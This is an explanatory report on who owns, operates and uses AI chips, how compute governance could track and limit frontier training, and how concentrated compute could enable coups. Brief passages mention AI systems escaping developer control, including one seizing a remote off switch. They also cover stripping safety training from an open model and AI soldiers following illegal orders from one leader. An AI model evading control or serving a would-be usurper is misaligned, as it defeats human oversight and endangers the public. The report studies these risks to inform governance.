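# How the ownership, location and concentration of AI compute affect safety and power

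## What AI compute is, who owns it and who uses it

AI compute is the computing capacity that companies, governments and researchers use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Most of it consists of specialised chips, thousands of which work together in data centres. A few firms design these chips, and one company makes nearly all of the advanced ones, mainly in Taiwan. A small group of American technology companies own most of the world's AI chips. Some of the best-known AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly all the compute they use.

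Unlike software, chips cannot be copied for almost nothing, so many researchers and officials want to use chips and data centres to observe, steer or limit AI development, an approach called compute governance. They disagree about who should hold the chips and in which country, partly because they fear different things. Some worry about AI systems escaping their developers' control, or about criminals and hostile states misusing them. Others worry more that a small group could use AI to seize power, or that the United States and China could go to war over chip factories. Changing who holds the chips can lower one of these risks while raising another.

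### Training, inference and scale

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To train it, a developer feeds text through the model, measures how far its predictions fall from the real text, adjusts every parameter to shrink the error, and repeats this across trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers call running the finished model "inference". One answer takes far less compute than a training run, but a company with a billion users has to produce a great many answers, and it must divide its chips between the two jobs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training.

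As a rule of thumb, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or C ≈ 6ND. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second at its theoretical peak, so a single H100 would need about 95 years. Ten thousand of them would need three and a half days at that peak, but much longer in practice, because no real run gets near it.

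Bigger models with more training data make fewer mistakes, and they improve along fairly regular curves called scaling laws, which rest mostly on empirical evidence. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, came from training compute, methods shared across the field, the developer's own methods, and peculiarities of the individual model. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which would take a model from 50% to about 69%. The best model at the end of the period had used nearly 5,000 times the compute of the best one at the start. Compute accounted for 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's.

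Across all 809 models, rather than just those at the frontier, compute explained only about a third of the differences in score. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest fixed score fell 50-fold in about two years. The frontier result compares only two models (Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5) on one test, although a mathematics test gave a similar result, with compute accounting for around three-quarters of the difference. The measure also covers only training, so it leaves out the compute that newer models use while working through a hard question, which has grown since.

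Still, a developer who is short of chips will struggle to be the first to reach a new level of ability, but once somebody has reached it, others can follow later with far less hardware. Rationing compute therefore looks better suited to delaying someone's access to a capability than to preventing it permanently.

Most of the growth in training compute has come from buying more and better chips. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, attributes about 40% of the growth to larger numbers of chips, 27% to better chips, and the remaining third to longer training runs.

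### From a chip design to a developer's model

An AI chip goes through many stages between being designed and running a chatbot, and at each stage different people can stop it or send it elsewhere.

The five largest designers of AI chips are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that they had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025, and that Nvidia accounts for about half of those chips and over 66% of the computing capacity. Buyers want more chips than they can get, so a designer has real power over who receives them first and can refuse to sell to a buyer. The designer has less control after the sale, because someone else operates the chips, though it still supplies software and the next generation of chips.

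Nvidia designs its chips and sends the designs to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. A factory can decline a chip designer's order, or a government can forbid the factory to accept it. American export controls, which restrict the chips and chipmaking tools that companies may sell to certain countries, cut Huawei's access to TSMC. Huawei now makes its Ascend chips through a separate chain of suppliers.

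The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of very fast memory that sit beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of this memory. They ship it to TSMC, which joins it with the processor into one chip, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI judges that memory was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025. A memory maker that favours one customer therefore decides where some AI compute goes.

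The chips are then sold, often through a firm that assembles servers, and may cross a border. The exporting government can restrict sales at this stage. The United States extended its export controls in April 2025 to the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and partly relaxed them later that year. Smugglers also divert chips at this stage.

Then the chip goes into a data centre, where it draws about 1,000 watts at full load. Once it is there, the firm that runs the building or the utility that supplies the power can switch it off. Courts and governments with authority over the site can order them to do so.

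A cloud company that owns a chip uses software to assign it to a customer and can lock that customer out remotely, though its contracts limit when it may do so. Owners can also redirect chips on a very large scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that in 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to its competitor Anthropic.

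The developer is last in line. It decides whether to use the chip to train a new model, run experiments or answer users, and it can shut down any model it runs itself. It has less control when a cloud company sells access to the developer's model as the cloud company's own service. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models this way, on chips that OpenAI does not control.

These powers take effect at very different speeds. If a chip designer or factory refuses an order, the customer keeps using the chips it already has and may not feel the loss for months or years. A cloud company or data-centre operator can stop a running system the same day, so only these companies can do much about an AI system that is already misbehaving.

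### Owner, operator, user and jurisdiction

When people write that a company or a country "has" a certain amount of compute, they can mean any of four things. It may own the chips, operate the data centre that houses them, or use them, which means deciding what they calculate. A country may also have jurisdiction over them, which means its law applies, and more than one country can have jurisdiction at once.

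A company can get computing capacity by owning both the chips and the building that houses them. It can also lease a building and fill it with its own chips, as Oracle largely does. Oracle told investors that the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes on computing equipment rather than land and facilities, and Epoch AI uses this statement as evidence of how many chips Oracle buys. Or a company can rent cloud capacity, paying by the hour or under a contract of several years to use another company's chips over a network, without owning the chips or the building. OpenAI rents from Oracle and others, so a chip that runs ChatGPT may belong to Oracle and be in a building owned by a third company.

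In practice, the arrangements are more complicated. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud firms and rents it out to its own customers, while Meta owns a very large number of chips but also rents more from Google and from CoreWeave, a specialised AI cloud company. Outside investors may own part of a data centre through a joint venture, and lenders may hold it as security for a loan.

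More than one country's laws can apply to the same compute. A data centre in Frankfurt is subject to German law because of its location. If an American company runs it, American law applies too. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities with a valid order demand data that an American provider controls, even if the data are stored abroad. China also makes legal demands on Chinese companies beyond its borders. The United States claims authority over many advanced chips that foreign firms make with American technology, wherever those chips end up.

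The location of a data centre does not determine who uses its chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can reach many of the largest systems remotely through the cloud. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a University of Oxford study of "compute sovereignty" that looked at where data centres are, which cloud companies run them and who makes the chips inside. A country can have data centres on its own soil and still depend on an American cloud company and on Nvidia. This is one reason the term "sovereign compute" causes confusion. Here it means capacity that a state can rely on without another state's consent, but some governments and sellers use it for any data centre on home soil.

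### Who owns the chips

No public register of AI chips exists, and the best public estimates come from Epoch AI. To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU (its in-house AI chip) can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because memory and software also affect how useful a chip is, and Epoch AI regards it as most accurate for training.

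Epoch AI estimates that, on this scale, five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These very large data-centre owners, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone held around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the total. Nearly 4 million of those came from its own TPUs, with an uncertainty range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The other four had relied mostly on Nvidia chips.

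To get these numbers, Epoch first estimates how many chips were sold, using the revenue that chip sellers report and estimates of average prices. It then divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts publish guesses at each customer's share. Epoch checks these guesses against what the customers spend on buildings and equipment. For example, it raised its figure for Meta from 11% to about 13% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, because at 11% the portion of Meta's spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, during a buying boom. Epoch counts chips that a cloud company rents out as belonging to the cloud company.

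The 71% figure is quite uncertain. In April 2026, a day after publishing it, Epoch AI removed about a million H100-equivalents from its total, around 5%, because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. If the published share still included that mistake, the true share would be nearer 75%. Either way, a handful of firms own most of the stock. It is less clear whether their share is still rising. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers, which would lower the share. Google's TPU production has been growing very quickly, which would raise it, though some of those chips were due to go to outside buyers such as Anthropic.

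### Who uses them

Ownership says little about who is training the most capable models. For the five American companies that it believes have the most compute for this work, Epoch has made separate estimates of use, which cover research, training and inference:

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median, H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
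| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert that capacity into a number of chips, using the power draw of the Nvidia models on sale at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million chips, which is close to the power-based estimate. For Anthropic, the main evidence is a memo from its rival OpenAI that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch widened the range to allow for possible bias in the memo.

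The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the frontier AI divisions of their parent companies, are less certain. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 69%, or 3.4 million, were in operation. Google has said that around half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, which includes some sales of DeepMind's own models. Epoch guesses from this and other evidence that DeepMind had 46% of the compute in operation, or 1.6 million H100-equivalents, but the share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Meta's split of compute between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram is no better known, and Epoch calls its estimate "pretty rough".

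The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The world total is also uncertain. Sellers had shipped about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take weeks or months to install. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million were in operation, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it is two quarters, the total is about 12 million and the share is 51%. The 51% is probably a little too high, because a longer delay would also mean fewer working chips at Google and Meta. The five developers would have 27% of the 16 million if they were all at the bottom of their ranges, and 55% if they were all at the top. The safest estimate seems to be somewhat under half.

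According to Epoch AI, the uses of the rest of the world's AI compute include recommendation systems, the work of smaller model developers, image and video generation, biology, and running open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world total, so their share is likely to increase.

### The same chips by country

Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. This is Epoch's newest estimate by country, dated October 2026, and it is based on customs records and domestic production figures. The 72% and the hyperscalers' 71% measure different things, since hyperscalers have many data centres outside the United States and other firms own many of the chips inside it.

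| Way of counting | Who leads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Nvidia | over 66% of capacity, late 2025 |
| Manufacturer | TSMC | nearly all leading-edge AI chips |
| Owner | five hyperscalers | 71%, end of 2025 |
| User | five frontier developers | about 38% of chips in operation, end of 2025 |
| Country | United States | 72% of compute since 2022 |

China's share of the world's AI compute is the least certain figure. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, counting only lawful purchases and Huawei's chips. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would add about three percentage points to China's share. Epoch AI reports that an older count of known computing clusters, from May 2025, gave China 15% and the United States about three-quarters. The Federal Reserve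 (2026) treats such data on Chinese systems as a lower bound because much of the country's infrastructure is hidden from outsiders. None of these figures measures how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. A building-by-building count would be more direct, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which relies on satellite images and permits, covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026.

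These numbers also go out of date quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

Which count matters depends on what a government wants to do. A rule for American cloud companies would cover their data centres in other countries, while a rule for data centres in the United States would miss those but cover many smaller owners. Pressure on Nvidia would not affect Google's TPUs. Pressure on TSMC would affect the supply of nearly every advanced chip except Huawei's, but not the millions of chips already running.

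## The case that concentrated compute makes AI easier to govern

A government can much more easily find out who is training the most capable AI models, and stop a training run that looks dangerous, if every such run needs tens of thousands of scarce chips in a building that draws as much power as a town. This is the basic case for compute governance. Its supporters mostly worry about people losing control of very capable AI systems, and about criminals or hostile states misusing them.

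Tim Hwang, a technology policy researcher, was among the first to point to hardware as a means of governing AI, in 2018. Nineteen researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities set out the standard case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). They argued that chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI and described twelve ways to make use of this, though they did not endorse all twelve and disagreed about which were desirable.

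### Why chips and not data or algorithms

Large AI clusters are hard to hide, unlike algorithms, which can be stored on a laptop. Amazon announced a cluster with 20,000 H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. Such a site needs permits and a power supply, and it is visible in satellite images. In 2023, only about 140 data centres had more than 100 megawatts of capacity. However, satellite images cannot show what the chips are calculating, most large data centres do ordinary computing, and a determined state might build underground.

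Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can keep others from using them, and a chip busy with one customer's work cannot do another's. Data and algorithms are different because once somebody has published them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and the original owner still has them. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

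Compute can also be measured. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the value of a new idea or a talented research team. Finally, the chip supply chain is concentrated in a few companies. A new chip factory takes years and billions of dollars to build, so a buyer those companies turn away cannot quickly find another source.

Sastry and colleagues rated the ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on all four properties:

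| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The bottom row matters because most product regulation covers how people use a finished product, and governments could try to regulate AI the same way. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why regulating use would not be enough for the worst risks. First, thieves or hostile states could copy a model and run it on relatively few chips, where no regulator would find it. Second, a model can do great harm without being widely used. If it designs a new pathogen once, the design can spread without it. They conclude that governments also need to watch models being developed, and developers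 need the most chips in one place during training.

They group the uses of compute for governing AI under three headings. Visibility means knowing who is building what, allocation means influencing who gets computing capacity, and enforcement means preventing or punishing violations of the rules. Governments have since tried a version of each.

### Visibility: training thresholds

A regulator cannot examine every AI model, so it needs a way to pick out the few that deserve attention. The amount of compute in a training run is a rough guide to how capable a general-purpose model will be, and a developer can estimate it before the run starts:

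total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach. They fall short of the peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Sastry and colleagues assume 30% utilisation and a peak of 990 trillion operations a second for an H100. (This is half the speed given earlier because it refers to 16-bit rather than 8-bit arithmetic.) Ten thousand H100s would then do 10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is 2.6 × 10²³ a day. They would reach 10²⁵ operations after 39 days, or after 29 days at 40% utilisation.

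The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. The model with 100 billion parameters in the earlier example, at 6 × 10²⁴ operations, would fall below the threshold. A developer would not cross it by accident, because 10²⁵ operations would cost about $52 million at the cloud price that Sastry and colleagues used, $5.60 an hour for each H100.

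For the largest developers, however, the threshold is now very low. If OpenAI had used all of its estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents for a single training run at the end of 2025, the run would have passed 10²⁵ operations in under six hours. Sastry and colleagues recommended that regulators review such thresholds at least once a year.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report very large computing clusters and training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later that year, California used the same 10²⁶ threshold in a law on frontier developers.

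### Allocation: checking who rents

A threshold relies on the developer's honesty unless someone else can see the training run. When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company can see the run, because it already counts chip-hours for billing and knows what kinds of chips the customer uses and how they are connected. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest "know your customer" checks like those banks have long carried out. The provider would find out who the customer is, report very large jobs to the government, and refuse or cut off customers who break the rules. Providers would apply conditions set by governments rather than their own, since they make money by accepting customers.

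A customer could get round this by splitting a training run among several providers so that none of them sees a job large enough to report. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this "compute structuring", after the practice of breaking up bank deposits to avoid money-laundering reports. Providers could look for the traffic between the parts of the run, but they would have to share information with each other, and the customer could disguise the pattern. Kryś, Sharma and Egan thought work on customer checks was moving too slowly to deal with the problem.

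The most important customer checks now in force come from an American export rule of 19 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company headquartered in China or another listed country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s, a figure also given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. At 30% utilisation, 750 H100s would take about 17 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so the American limit covers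 computing on a much smaller scale.

The rule makes the supplier responsible for the data centre's checks on its customers, and the supplier must keep records of how the data centre finds out who owns them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that it counts as a warning sign if a data centre refuses to answer or can't. Capacity in linked data centres is added together, which makes it harder for a customer to stay under the threshold by splitting up its rentals, although a provider may not know that its customer is also renting elsewhere.

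The rule may face a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department used to advise that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, and had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The department is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

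The bigger gap for the safety case is that the rule sorts customers mainly by the country of their parent company. An American or European developer recklessly training a model on rented chips would easily pass these checks. Although the rule does not regulate safety, it does build up the habits and records that a safety regulator would need.

### Enforcement: chips that report their location

Customer checks don't help if the chips end up with a different owner in another country. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry that would give each advanced chip an identity and record every sale. They also describe chips with a built-in licence that a regulator would renew periodically. If the licence expired, the chip would slow down or stop. They call such hardware controls highly speculative and worth researching rather than ready to use.

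Checking a chip's location is a more modest step. In one common proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Light travels through optical fibre at about five microseconds per kilometre. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres of cable away, which is too close for it to be in southern China, about twice as far away. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key or finding a faster route for the signal.

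The main US bill on this is the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, but accounts differ on what it requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a press release from the House committee on China, describes it as requiring location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version does not force companies to add location tracking or a remote off switch, and lets them count existing security practices instead.

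The bill then became part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. In November, the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 4 December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had cleared it for the final text. It would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The "or" could matter a lot, since a company might be able to comply by keeping better stock records instead of tracking the chips' location. The bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

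An industry group that includes Nvidia had said that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November, Eastland reports, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (smaller, specialised cloud companies) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, although owners can tamper with software more easily than with hardware.

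Location checks would help most against smuggling, but they cannot show what a chip is calculating or for whom. If a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia, the check will correctly show that the chip is in Malaysia, so location checks have to be combined with customer checks.

### A slowdown or halt that others can verify

Some people want to go further and have countries agree to slow or stop the development of more capable AI, but each country would fear that the others were cheating. An agreement about algorithms would be almost impossible to verify, so proposals for a halt tend to focus on chips. Inspectors would need to know how many chips exist, where they are, and what they are used for, and all of this is easier to check if most of the chips are in a few large sites.

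Sastry and colleagues discuss several arrangements of this kind. The crudest is a yearly quota on chip production. Another is a "compute reserve," in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips and then sell them, or rent out capacity on them, at a pace they considered safe. The authors imagine a review every six months, after which the reserve might fill only half of the orders. Both arrangements would slow growth without affecting the chips that companies already have.

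A joint international project, sometimes called a "CERN for AI" after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, would put much of the most advanced work in one place, where members could pause it if they became worried. It would also help members check that no country was secretly running a project of similar size, because the more computing capacity each country commits to the shared project, the less it is likely to have left for a secret one. Another proposal is for chips that would start a large training run only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them.

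Inspectors must count chips more accurately to prevent smaller runs. Ten thousand H100s can do 10²⁵ operations in 39 days, and they are only one in every 2,000 of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that sellers had shipped by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips alone number between 290,000 and 1.6 million, so nobody could currently verify a worldwide ban on runs of that size. A cap at 10²⁷ operations would be much easier to verify, because 10,000 hidden chips would need more than ten years to reach it. A registry would also have to include Huawei's chips, which come from a separate supply chain. Sastry and colleagues warned that export controls give China more reason to build its own supply chain, and that doing so would make compute less useful as a tool of governance.

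So limiting training runs to about the size of today's largest looks much easier to verify than limiting them to the size of runs from a few years ago. The higher limit would work only as long as dangerous training needs about as many chips as today's largest runs, in so few places.

### Training spread over many sites

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways of spreading out a training run. In distributed training, one company coordinates several of its own data centres. In decentralised training, many owners contribute chips over the internet, ideally with nobody in charge.

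Companies already train models across several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for its Gemini models. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a much larger hypothetical run, using 10 gigawatts of capacity across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would train a copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites would combine their corrections every few seconds over 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

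This poses little threat to detection. The smallest of the 23 sites would still have 300 megawatts of capacity, more than ten times that of Amazon's 20,000-chip cluster, and one company would own the whole network. But inspectors would need to add up the activity at several sites, and they could no longer rule out a data centre because it was too small to host a frontier run alone. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power.

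Training over the ordinary internet is a more serious challenge. The usual method needs so much communication that a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years to train at a typical home upload speed. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, avoids much of this communication. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before synchronizing with the others, which cuts traffic by a factor of 500 with only a small loss in quality. Developers can also compress the data they send.

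Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest models trained over the internet had used around 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. One of them, INTELLECT-1, had 10 billion parameters and took about 6 × 10²² operations to train. The compute used in such projects had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold at the frontier. If both trends continued, internet-trained models would catch up in about five and a half years.

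In March 2026, *Covenant-72B* (2026) described a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers had trained over ordinary internet connections. Anyone could join or leave during the run. The model was broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size. That is an advance on INTELLECT-1, but the comparison does not include frontier models. By the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND, a model this size would need about 23 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's compute threshold, and INTELLECT-1 used one trillion.

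Volunteer training runs may not stay below 10²⁵ operations for long. Epoch AI estimated that the network behind Covenant-72B ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in late 2025. If it sustained that speed, it would pass 10²⁵ in a little over four months. At its peak, Folding@home, whose volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, was fast enough to perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. No data centre in such a network would need to look unusual, and a government might find no one it could order to stop the run.

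*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if this kind of training keeps scaling, frontier runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. It also describes the view of Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, that AI is "just distributed computing". Mueller thinks governing AI through compute would require control over all distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best.

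Mueller's objection is strong against attempts to control all AI, but much weaker against attempts to monitor the frontier. Low-communication training lets developers spread their chips across separate sites, but they need somewhat more chips in total. Extrapolating from small experiments, Epoch AI suggests that a run across 10,000 separate groups of chips would take about six times the compute for the same result. Kryś and colleagues also point out that the largest companies can adopt any useful new method themselves and have far more chips to use it on. Epoch AI thinks volunteer networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but doubts that they will reach the frontier this decade.

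### Cheaper, smaller and open models

Falling compute requirements are probably the bigger problem, because they affect everyone and require no clever networking. If the compute needed for some dangerous ability fell 50-fold in about two years, as Mertens and colleagues found for a modest test score, a training run that takes 10²⁵ operations today would then take 2 × 10²³. A developer could do that in 39 days with 200 H100s instead of 10,000. The rate may well be slower for harder abilities, but even a much slower fall would eventually make the training run too small for a regulator to notice.

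Sastry and colleagues accept this but reply that better methods help the leaders too. As long as more compute produces better models, the most capable ones will come from a few companies with enormous clusters, and a government can watch those companies.

Whether governing compute is enough depends on the danger. If the fear is that a system more capable than any before it will escape its developer's control, the frontier is the right place to look, and large clusters are a good way to find it. Controls on compute offer less lasting protection against a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon, because that help requires only a fixed level of ability, and the controls just delay the day when that ability becomes cheap. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the delay to build defences, for instance by giving compute to researchers who work on cybersecurity and protection against pandemics.

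Some specialised models don't need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ operations to train, around a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Biden's order set a lower threshold for biological models for this reason, but a lower threshold also covers more research that is harmless.

Open-weight models pose a different problem, because the expensive training is already over when somebody downloads them. Researchers removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. Volunteers can also try to make an open model more capable. In 2025, Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by further training an open model with 32 billion parameters on more than 800 groups of chips connected over the internet. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. But they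 expect this later stage of training to suit scattered chips well, because most of the work is generating answers, which each machine can do on its own.

Compute still limits what people can do with an open model. Running thousands of copies takes specialised chips, usually in a data centre, and a government can order the owner to switch them off. But rules about chips won't stop one person from using a single copy.

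### Privacy and abuse

Sastry and colleagues discuss at length how the same powers could do harm in the wrong hands. Cloud customers keep personal data and trade secrets on the machines they rent, and monitoring could expose both. A government office that collected reports on every large training run would attract spies, and a leak could help competitors copy the models the government was worried about. Hackers could gain control of a remote off switch, and so could an AI system that its developers no longer controlled.

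Their main safeguard is to leave small users alone. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule for these chips alone would leave almost all computing unaffected. They would also use compute controls only against harms so large that punishment afterwards would be inadequate, and would set legal limits on what regulators may ask for. They hope monitoring methods can confirm that a training run followed the rules without revealing anything else about it, but these methods still need research.

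These safeguards become harder to maintain as compute requirements fall. If a few hundred chips are enough for dangerous training, a regulator who wants to keep up also has to watch universities and small companies, which makes it harder to leave small users alone as promised.

Technical safeguards also do little to constrain whoever is in charge. The people running a compute reserve could decide how fast a whole field advances, and anyone with a veto over large training runs could block a rival's work for selfish reasons. Sastry and colleagues write that, in the worst case, a single international AI project could make it easier for an oppressive government to monopolise the technology.

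## The case that concentrated compute gives too few people too much power

Some researchers worry more about who will control AI than about people losing control of it. They fear that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize and keep power over a country, and they think concentrated compute makes this more likely.

The argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to collect taxes, and workers have to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, go on strike or change sides, which gives them some power even in a country without free elections. If AI systems could do all this work, a ruler with enough chips to run them would no longer need these people's consent.

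Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make this argument at length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-level system, if such systems needed no more computation than a human brain. Each copy would work around the clock, about five times as many hours as a person, so the company would have the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers.

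The assumption about the brain is far from certain, but even a much smaller number of AI workers would be a lot. If each one needed a whole H100, the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could do the work of nearly nine million people. By comparison, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*.

All of this concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, along with robots that can replace soldiers. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that such capabilities were far beyond the AI of the time, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought they could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

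### AI-enabled coups

Forethought describes three things that would make a coup easier, and they depend on compute to different degrees.

One danger is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers during a crisis, and the head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developer trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority, so in some situations they would carry out an illegal order. This danger has little to do with who owns the chips, since a country with hundreds of competing data centres could make the same mistake.

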